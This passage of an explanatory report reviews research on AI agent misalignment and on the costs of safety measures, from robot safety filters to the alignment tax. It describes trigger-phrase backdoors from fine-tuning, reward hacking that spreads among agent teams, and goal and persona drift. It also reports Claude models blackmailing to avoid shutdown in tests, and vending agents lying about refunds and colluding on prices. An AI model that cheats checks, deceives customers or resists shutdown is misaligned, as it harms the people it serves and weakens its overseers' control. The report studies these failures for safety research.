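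Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on flawed code when the user had requested it, for example to teach a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to have occurred because the answers fitted a character who harms people without telling them, and the fine-tuning strengthened that character in general.

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues put a short trigger phrase into the requests that had flawed answers and left it out of the requests that had good ones. The model trained on these examples gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the trigger and about half the time with it. A tester who didn't know the phrase could ask hundreds of questions and find nothing wrong.

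Later work reproduced the main effect with other data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and nearly all their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity they associated with a toxic character grew stronger in the misaligned models.

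In the OpenAI work, fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's earlier behaviour. At least in these experiments, the damage was therefore broad but easy to repair once noticed. Noticing it is harder, because someone who fine-tunes a coding agent will probably test only its code.

Most owners don't train their agents on sabotage, so the original experiment seems far from ordinary practice. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more likely route to misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of the relevant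 tests. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but some misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

In the packing example, this would mean that the arm learned more from the box counter than how to send empty boxes. That is unlikely, because a packing arm has no broad habits to corrupt. But a language model that directs several robots does, and a badly chosen reward could shift them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that most of the wider misconduct disappeared when the training instructions stated that cheating was acceptable there. The model still learned to cheat on those tasks, but presumably permitted cheating is not closely tied to other bad habits.

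### What other agents do to it

Tests usually examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly put agents in teams where they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether this matters, with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or write code that produced the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade the last option. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% broke this rule. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission had been accepted or rejected.

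The table shows how often agents cheated in different conditions. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
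| An accepted cheat, followed by a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, followed by the same warning | 20% |

A low rate of cheating in individual tests can be misleading for a team. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If an automated check accepts that cheat and all the agents see it, 94% of them may cheat in the next round. The expected share of agents cheating in that round is about two-thirds, compared with 7% when agents work alone.

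Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply supplies a method that works. Both seem to contribute. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so the method alone had some effect. Permission had a larger effect: when lone agents saw no cheat but were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

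It is debatable whether the agents' aims changed. The experiment didn't alter the models' parameters, and the effect mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. One could say that these agents always had a conditional aim, to follow the rule unless cheating seems acceptable here, and that tests of lone agents never met the condition. An owner faces the same risk whether the aims changed or were always conditional, but the second description suggests two cheap precautions, which are starting each task with a fresh agent and including a teammate's cheat in the tests.

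The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. At 95% confidence, its cheating rate in that situation is below about 3.5%, which is strong evidence of stability under this one perturbation. In another study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish a lasting ranking of companies.

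All the problems were programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But something similar has happened without one. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick spread through the group within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

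Honest agents can also slow the spread of cheating. In Vaid's larger experiments, each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after cheating first spread from a planted cheater, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, so an automated check that accepts bad work does harm beyond letting that one result through.

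Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether an agent misbehaves because of the agents around it or whether agents that already misbehave find each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem in discussing a group of OpenAI agents that shared tricks on a message board. An agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence on this point than the incident because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

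### Losing the aim and losing the thread

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but this doesn't show that their goals have changed. Suppose an agent buys stock for a shop at good prices early in the year but buys badly by the end. It may have become less competent, for example by losing track of what it ordered, or it may now be pursuing another goal, such as pleasing its suppliers. Researchers call the second change goal drift.

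The results of an agent's actions can help distinguish drifted aims from lost competence. An agent whose aims have drifted tends to pursue some other goal effectively, while one that has lost competence tends to achieve nothing. Asking the agent to state its goal also helps. If it states the right goal and has the means to pursue it but does something else, forgetting the instruction can't explain its behavior.

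*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) reports the first systematic tests of goal drift. Each agent was given a goal in a simulated stock market, such as maximising profit, and then saw messages and news that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. The simulations ran to more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. All the agents drifted to some degree, although the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal. Agents became more prone to copy patterns from their own earlier actions as the record of the simulation grew longer.

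Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent that puts 70 of its 100 units into the right stocks and 30 into the wrong ones scores 0.3, and so does one that puts 40 into the right stocks and leaves 60 uninvested. The first agent is partly pursuing the wrong goal, while the second is only idle, so telling drift from incompetence requires looking at the trades.

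Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. This is a real improvement, but each model had only ten runs, which is too few to rule out drift in a quarter of runs.

The newer models did much worse when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version. If a company replaces an old agent with a better one partway through a job, the new agent may therefore pick up the old one's faults, much as Vaid's agents adopted their teammates' cheats.

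Some of these failures look more like a loss of competence. In the hardest version, most models stated the right goal and invested new money to match it, but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agents to use the whole budget. In one test, a clearer instruction about existing holdings brought GPT-5 mini back to the goal, so at least in that case the model had probably misunderstood the job.

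An agent with good aims may still depart from an instruction. In a second simulation, agents were told to put insured patients first in an emergency room and were scored as drifting when they put the sickest first, which many people would want them to do. Stability is also unwelcome when the owner changes her mind. Halfway through another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the instructions with the emissions goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old one. An owner wants the agent to stay disposed to do what she wants, which includes changing its current task when she says so.

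A related change is persona drift, in which the character a model presents shifts. Kenneth Li and colleagues measured it in 2024 by having pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with instructions to behave in a certain way. Within eight rounds, the chatbots followed those instructions noticeably less well. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues examined three open models and found a direction in their internal activity that distinguishes the usual helpful assistant from other characters. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI, so the topic mattered as well as the length. Limiting movement along this direction roughly halved the harmful answers to prompts that tried to draw the model into another character, with little loss of ability.

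Agents that run a business for weeks or months show how these failures combine. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business in which an agent starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended below $500. In one run, the model misjudged when a delivery would arrive, decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

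The agent wrongly believed that the business had closed. The fee would have been improper if it had, so the fault lay in the agent's belief and not in its aims. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the model's memory filled up, which suggests that more memory alone wouldn't have prevented them.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. The model sold goods below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Around April 1 it insisted for a while that it was a person who would deliver orders in a blazer, then returned to normal. The invented account was incompetence, and the claim to be a person was a brief persona drift. The discounts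 are harder to classify. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers. If so, the discounts came from an aim the model already had, which overrode the one Anthropic assigned, and not from drift.

Better models have since run such businesses more profitably, but not always more honestly. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 earned about $8,000 in a later version of the simulation, but also lied to a customer about a refund it never paid and agreed on prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it kept that goal throughout the simulated year. It would therefore have scored extremely well on a test for goal drift, despite its dishonesty.

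### How far good training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can stay aligned outside the tests. The work began with the finding that Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

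The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 cases that resembled the tests and showed an AI behaving well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used similar cases in which the AI also explained its values and reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A very different and much smaller set of examples produced the same result. In each one, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the model for advice, so the model had no chance to blackmail anyone. Training on three million tokens of this material worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its conduct. Training directly on test-like cases improved the test scores without reducing misconduct in the audit, so a system trained that way can look aligned when it isn't.

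The quality of the reasoning in the training answers seems to matter at least as much as whether the setting is advice or practice. The advice data went through several stages of writing, and in the last one a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left that step out, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%.

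Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Alignment pretraining is a related approach that adds such material earlier in training. Using a large set of both documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better before later reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout it.

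*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some support from outside the Claude tests. In it, AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each of these failures already had a good public test, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

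Lindsey, however, thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at the same company as Kutasov and colleagues and wrote seven months after them, so ignorance of their results can't explain this view.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over to quite different situations, but they didn't show that most training does, and their own first attempt failed to carry over. Even their successful models had learned some things narrowly, giving different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes and when they asked what the model itself believes. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though a name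 should not affect whether an agent sabotages cancer research.

The result on later training is also weaker than it first appears, because the reinforcement learning in that experiment used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Good aims might not survive training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages it, as the packing arm's did when it discovered the empty box.

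## What safety costs in physical robots

A light curtain stops a robot arm regardless of its control policy's goal, so it protects people even if the policy's training has gone wrong. It also stops the arm when a colleague is only walking past. Safety measures make jobs take longer because the robot stops needlessly and moves more slowly, and they sometimes prevent it from finishing.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

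Speed and separation monitoring aims to stop a robot before a person can touch it. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to stop when that distance falls below the protective distance, which is the space the robot needs to stop in time. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out how to calculate the protective distance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, made this calculation binding (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

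For a robot that brakes evenly, the protective distance is

S = v_h(t_r + v/a) + v·t_r + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed towards the person, v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, t_r is the time the safety system takes to react, and a is the robot's deceleration when it brakes. C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

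Suppose the packing arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², with an allowance of 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 1.0/2) | 0.96 m |
| Arm's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 1.0² / (2 × 2) | 0.25 m |
| Allowance C | | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | | 1.51 m |

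A robot that takes long to stop needs a lot of room even if it hardly travels while braking, because a person can keep moving toward it until it stops. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. The person's movement during that time required 0.85 m, nearly two-thirds of the total separation distance.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the same formula for v, which gives the highest speed allowed at a given distance. With the values above, the arm may move at up to 0.61 m/s when someone is 1 m away and must stop when they come within 0.36 m.

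A larger protective distance slows the work because more people come within it and the arm has to stop more often. Suppose packing a box takes 40 seconds of gripping and waiting plus 20 m of movement, and each stop adds 20 seconds. The table is based on two people an hour coming within 0.87 m of the arm, ten within 1.51 m and 45 within 3.16 m.

| Arm's speed | Protective distance | Stops per hour | Boxes per hour |
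|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.87 m | 2 | 44.5 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.51 m | 10 | 56.7 |
| 2.0 m/s | 3.16 m | 45 | 54.0 |

Interruptions by passers-by cancel out the fastest arm's advantage. If the supervisor ran the arm at 1.0 m/s but set the distance at 3.16 m as a precaution, she would get 45 boxes an hour, a fifth fewer than at the distance the formula requires.

The best setting therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) measured this with cameras at two companies' working robot stations. They replayed the recorded movements against each permitted distance and counted the stops each would have caused. At one station they proposed cutting the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still met the separation requirement.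 Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two stations, though two are too few to predict what other factories would gain.

Continuously recalculating the required distance between robot and person could save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite research in which a controller cut task time this way by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed distance, but that work assumed the robot always knew exactly where the person was. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that continuously track the person and let a robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 m away. A light curtain can't support this because it detects only that someone has crossed it.

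Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit a third company for their study, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a set-up that had already passed its safety tests, because any change meant the paperwork of a new risk assessment. In a German survey they cite, 75% of the firms that install robots said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

### Limiting the force of contact

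If a person and a robot have to work closely together, engineers can allow contact and limit how much it hurts. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The standard distinguishes an impact, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, in which it is trapped against something. The installer has to find where contact could happen, measure the force and pressure there with a special instrument, and adjust the robot until both are within the limits.

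A simple model shows why this usually means slowing down. Treat the hand as a spring of stiffness k, and let μ be the effective mass in the collision, which depends on both the arm and the hand. The spring has to absorb the energy ½μv², so the peak force is v√(μk), and the highest permitted speed is

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

If the force limit is 200 newtons, the contact stiffness k is 80,000 N/m and the effective mass μ is 0.5 kg, the arm may move at up to 1.0 m/s. A hand trapped against a table can't recoil, so the effective mass rises to that of the arm's moving parts, say 8 kg, and the permitted speed falls to 0.25 m/s. Padding that makes the contact a quarter as stiff would double both speeds. A sharp bracket in the gripper may require a still lower speed, because it concentrates the force on a small area and reaches the pressure limit before the force limit.

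Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, point out that installers often take the lowest speed limit that applies anywhere in a robot's workspace and use it throughout. In the packing example, running the arm at 0.25 m/s throughout would cut output from 60 boxes an hour to 30, ignoring stops. If the arm slowed only on the fifth of its path where it could trap a hand, it would still pack 50 an hour.

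Bricher and Müller built a system that slows a robot only when a person comes close and sets its speed according to which part of the body is nearest. It shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They tested it on a single screwing task, and it is a research prototype without safety certification.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the required measurements and documents to raise engineering costs even for simple installations. For fast work, they think keeping people at a distance will often remain the better choice. They note that the standard's part on robots excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, so a household robot would need other rules.

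### Correcting the policy's commands

A safety filter is a program that checks each command from a policy and changes any that would break a safety rule. For example, it can slow a movement towards someone's hand without slowing a movement away from it.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), a number calculated from the current situation x. It is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the limit. To keep h(x) ≥ 0, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

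ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly the less of it remains.

Suppose the arm is 0.5 m from a resting hand and has to stay at least 0.2 m away. The barrier function is h = d − 0.2, where d is the distance, so h is now 0.3. If the arm approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed and ḣ = −v. The condition becomes −v + α(d − 0.2) ≥ 0, or

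v ≤ α(d − 0.2)

With α at 2 per second, the cap is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 m/s. If the policy outputs 1.0 m/s, the filter sends 0.6, the closest permitted command. At a distance of 0.3 m the cap is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero. An arm that always moves at the cap has a margin of 0.3e^(−2t) metres after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

The filter slows the arm near people. If the next bracket lies 0.25 m from the hand, the arm takes 0.9 seconds to reach it with the filter, compared with 0.25 seconds at 1.0 m/s. If the bracket lies 0.15 m from the hand, the arm can't fetch it until the person moves. A higher α would let the arm approach faster, but the arm would have to brake harder at the end.

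When an arm can move in many directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², the squared difference between its command u and the policy's command, subject to every barrier condition. In the simplest case, this removes only the excess speed towards the hazard and leaves sideways movement unchanged.

### How much success a filter costs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested such a filter in nine simulated scenarios in which three carriers moved a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. The table gives the averages. A collision step is a moment of the simulation in which a collision occurs.

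| Method | Success rate | Collision steps per 1,000 | Loads dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter with ordinary training | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter with SAGE training | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

With ordinary training, the filter removed 98.5% of the collision steps but lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. It also more than doubled the share of dropped loads, presumably because correcting one carrier's movement disturbs the others. A filter protects only against the harms its designers specified, and a dropped table can also injure someone.

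A filter makes ordinary training harder because it hides the policy's mistakes from the learning algorithm. In the one-dimensional example, the arm moves at 0.6 m/s whether the policy outputs 0.8 or 1.0, so training doesn't push the policy toward lower speeds. During training, SAGE therefore first applies a softer correction that reduces the excess speed without removing it. If it kept a fifth of the excess, the two commands would become 0.64 and 0.68, and the learning algorithm could tell them apart. The full filter still checks every command before a robot carries it out.

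The 3.7-point lead over the unfiltered robots does not show that safety can be added without lowering success, because the lead is small compared with the variation between test runs. SAGE also changes how the three carriers learn to work together, and that change alone raised the filtered robots' success from 59.3% to 66.9%. Li and colleagues did not give the unfiltered robots the same improvement, which might have helped them as well. In the scenario called Needle Gate, success was 68.7% without the filter and only 58.3% with SAGE. The evidence better supports the conclusion that training can recover most of the success lost to a filter.

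### Why success has to include harm

A plain success rate counts a delivered box as a success even if the arm knocked over a glass on the way. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore reports safe success, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task without a collision.

Agarwal's filter, or shield, guards the gripper, wrist and forearm of a simulated arm. The arm ran on π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models in the earlier tests of changed conditions, and worked near an object it was supposed to leave alone. That object moved in five of the six test conditions. An attempt counted as a collision if the arm shifted the object by more than a millimetre.

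The shield lowered collisions from 65.6% of attempts to 27.3%, while task success was 62.9% without the shield and 61.4% with it. Safe success rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task done, no collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Task done, with a collision | 33.6% | 11.0% |
| Task failed, no collision | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Task failed, with a collision | 32.0% | 16.3% |

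More than half of the unshielded arm's successes involved a collision. A buyer who compared only task success would see a slight advantage for the unshielded arm, because that measure excludes collision damage. If each completed task is worth 10 units, the unshielded arm's extra successes add an average of 0.155 units per attempt, but it also causes 0.38 more collisions per attempt. Leaving aside its price, the shield is worth using if a collision does damage worth more than about 0.4 units, or 4% of the value of a completed task.

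Some of those collisions were slight. If only real contact between the robot and the object counts, the rates fall to 53.9% without the shield and 13.2% with it, so the relative reduction from the shield is even larger.

In a simulation reported in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot pressed the right button in all nine runs without a filter and all nine with the complete filter. But in four of the unfiltered runs, its hand also touched something it was supposed to avoid, so safe success was 5 out of 9 without the filter and 9 out of 9 with it. Some of the test inputs were deliberately faulty, so the unfiltered runs overstate how often an ordinary operator would make such a mistake.

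Safe success also has a limitation. It scores every failure as zero, so a robot that never moves gets the same score as one that breaks everything in reach. Buyers should therefore also look at the collision rate and at how severe the collisions are, which no yes-or-no measure can show.

### Stopping, retreating or making a small correction

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, found that stopping, the obvious response to a dangerous command, can be a poor choice. In their simulations, a robot arm carried an object past a charged battery. The object could cause a short circuit if it came close to both terminals at once, so they counted a hazard whenever it came within 20 mm of both.

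The table shows the results for one of the filters, which intervened when the object was about to enter that zone. Each row covers 192 attempts.

| Response to a dangerous command | Task success | Attempts with a hazard | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Use a permitted command close to the policy's | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |

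Holding the arm still reduced successes by two-thirds and was no safer than retreating. A likely reason is that the arm got stuck. If it doesn't move, the policy receives almost the same camera image and issues the same dangerous command again. The last column supports this, since the filter replaced ten times as many commands when it held the arm still. Retreating puts the arm in a new position, from which the policy may find another way to the goal.

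The small correction works like the nearest-command rule, and it left far more hazards than retreating did. Cao and colleagues explain that it keeps the object close to the edge of the forbidden zone, where a small error can carry it in. The comparison used the same safety margin for every response, so it doesn't prove that small corrections are worse in general. A wider margin might have removed many of the remaining hazards with an acceptable loss of performance.

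Retreating was also the filter response with the highest success rate with a second policy and in new layouts. In the new layouts, the arm succeeded in 75.5% of attempts without a filter, 70.3% when it retreated and 54.2% when it held still. Someone walking past the arm might prefer that it hold still, though, because a retreating arm can hit a person behind it.

Liu and colleagues also tested their filter on a real humanoid robot. A person wearing a headset controlled the robot's arms and used a tool to operate one of two neighbouring switches, neither of which was live. The filter kept the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch. It changed 8.45% of the commands when the robot stood in one place and 26.78% when it stood in another, where the tool started much closer to the wrong switch.

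These rates don't measure how much the filter reduced the work done, because the operator deliberately moved towards the wrong switch in every round to test the filter, which increased the number of corrections. The robot never operated the wrong switch. It operated the right one in 10 of 12 rounds, and Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to the limited reach of its single tool.

In one of the 12 rounds, the filter held the arm still for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch in the filter's model, and the filter could no longer calculate a permitted movement. The stop ended when the operator ordered the arm back. Without an operator, the arm might have stayed there for the rest of the shift.

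### Where filters fail

A filter can only keep a robot away from things it has located correctly. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the object moved 300 mm during the task, and the arm hit the object in 46.0% of attempts without the shield and 22.4% with the shield. When the shield received the object's exact shape and movement from the simulator, the rate fell to 18.4%, so perception errors explain only some of the remaining collisions. Others may come from the shield's approximate predictions of the arm's movement, or from the elbow and upper arm, which the shield doesn't guard.

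When Cao and colleagues gave another of their filters wrong measurements, errors in the size of the carried object caused more hazards than larger errors in the positions of the terminals. Random errors of about 20 mm in each terminal's position raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%, while errors of about 10 mm in the object's size raised it to 12.0%. Underestimating the object's size makes both gaps look safer than they are, whereas a misplaced terminal can make one gap look too large and the other too small.

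Sometimes the filter locates the hazard correctly but too late. The barrier calculation assumed that the arm could slow from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s instantly. Suppose instead that the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². If the sensor first detects the hand when the arm is 0.5 m away and moving at 1.0 m/s, the arm travels another 0.35 m and stops 0.15 m from the hand, inside the 0.2 m limit. To prevent this, the filter would have had to slow the arm before the sensor detected the hand, which is what the protective distance is meant to ensure.

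Designers have to decide in advance what happens when no permitted command exists. Liu and colleagues' filter holds the arm still, which led to the 61-second stop. Agarwal's shield carries out the policy's original command, so it provides no protection in some of the situations that need it most.

Someone also has to tell the filter what counts as a hazard. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained filters to follow rules in everyday language, such as "avoid the wine bottle". In a simulated grasping task, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 60%, even though the filter was given the exact position of every object. When it used camera images instead, the success rate was 40%. In a table-wiping task, the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to less than 9%, and collisions were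 still common.

Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models to judge from images whether a robot had broken such a rule. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of the violations, so a filter that relied on it would miss almost half of them. For now, filters work best where an engineer can describe the hazard as a shape and a distance.

Nearly all the evidence on filters comes from simulations, where testers can cause hundreds of collisions without hurting anyone. Agarwal also ran a small physical test with a moving bottle or box in the arm's way. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the shield and 11 of 16 without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It completed 11 tasks with the shield and 13 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Liu and colleagues saw no wrong switches in 12 rounds,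 which is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

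## What safety costs in language-model agents

A safety filter corrects a physical robot's commands from outside and leaves its policy alone. Developers of language models use outside checks too, but they also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and that training can weaken skills that have nothing to do with danger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the resulting alignment tax as a subtraction:

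alignment tax = score on general tasks before safety training − score after it

If a software agent answers 70% of a set of science questions correctly before safety training and 66% afterwards, the tax is 4 percentage points. A negative tax means that the training improved the score.

How much performance a model loses to alignment depends heavily on which tasks are tested. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of a common alignment method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On average, the model lost 0.6 points at extracting information, 3.5 at producing JSON (a structured data format) and 30.2 at routing, which means choosing one label from a fixed list. The preferred answers in the training data were mostly wordy, which may be why routing, with its one-word answers, suffered most. The average loss over the three tasks is 11.4 points, which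 is far from the loss on any one of them. The routing loss would affect an agent that constantly has to choose between tools.

Points on a test don't translate directly into money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed measuring how much extra computation the safer model needs to get its old score back. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%, because each of those harder tasks needs three extra answers. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, which also counts the first answer.)

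### How the idea developed

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task. Small models wrote worse code with this prompt, apparently because it confused them, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On a text-prediction test called Lambada, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size.

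OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which, unlike a prompt, changes the network itself. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the trained model did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading, common sense and translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into RLHF, and people liked the answers just as much.

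Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the loss as it happened in a model with 3 billion parameters. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. They treated the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones. The best simple remedy they found was to average the parameters from before and after the training:

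θ_average = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

An α of 0 gives the old model, and an α of 1 gives the new one. Averaging the two beat nearly all the other methods in the comparison, including more complicated ones, but recovering the old skills still lowered the alignment reward somewhat.

### Why safety training damages other skills

A network uses the same parameters for safety and many other skills. Each training step computes a gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

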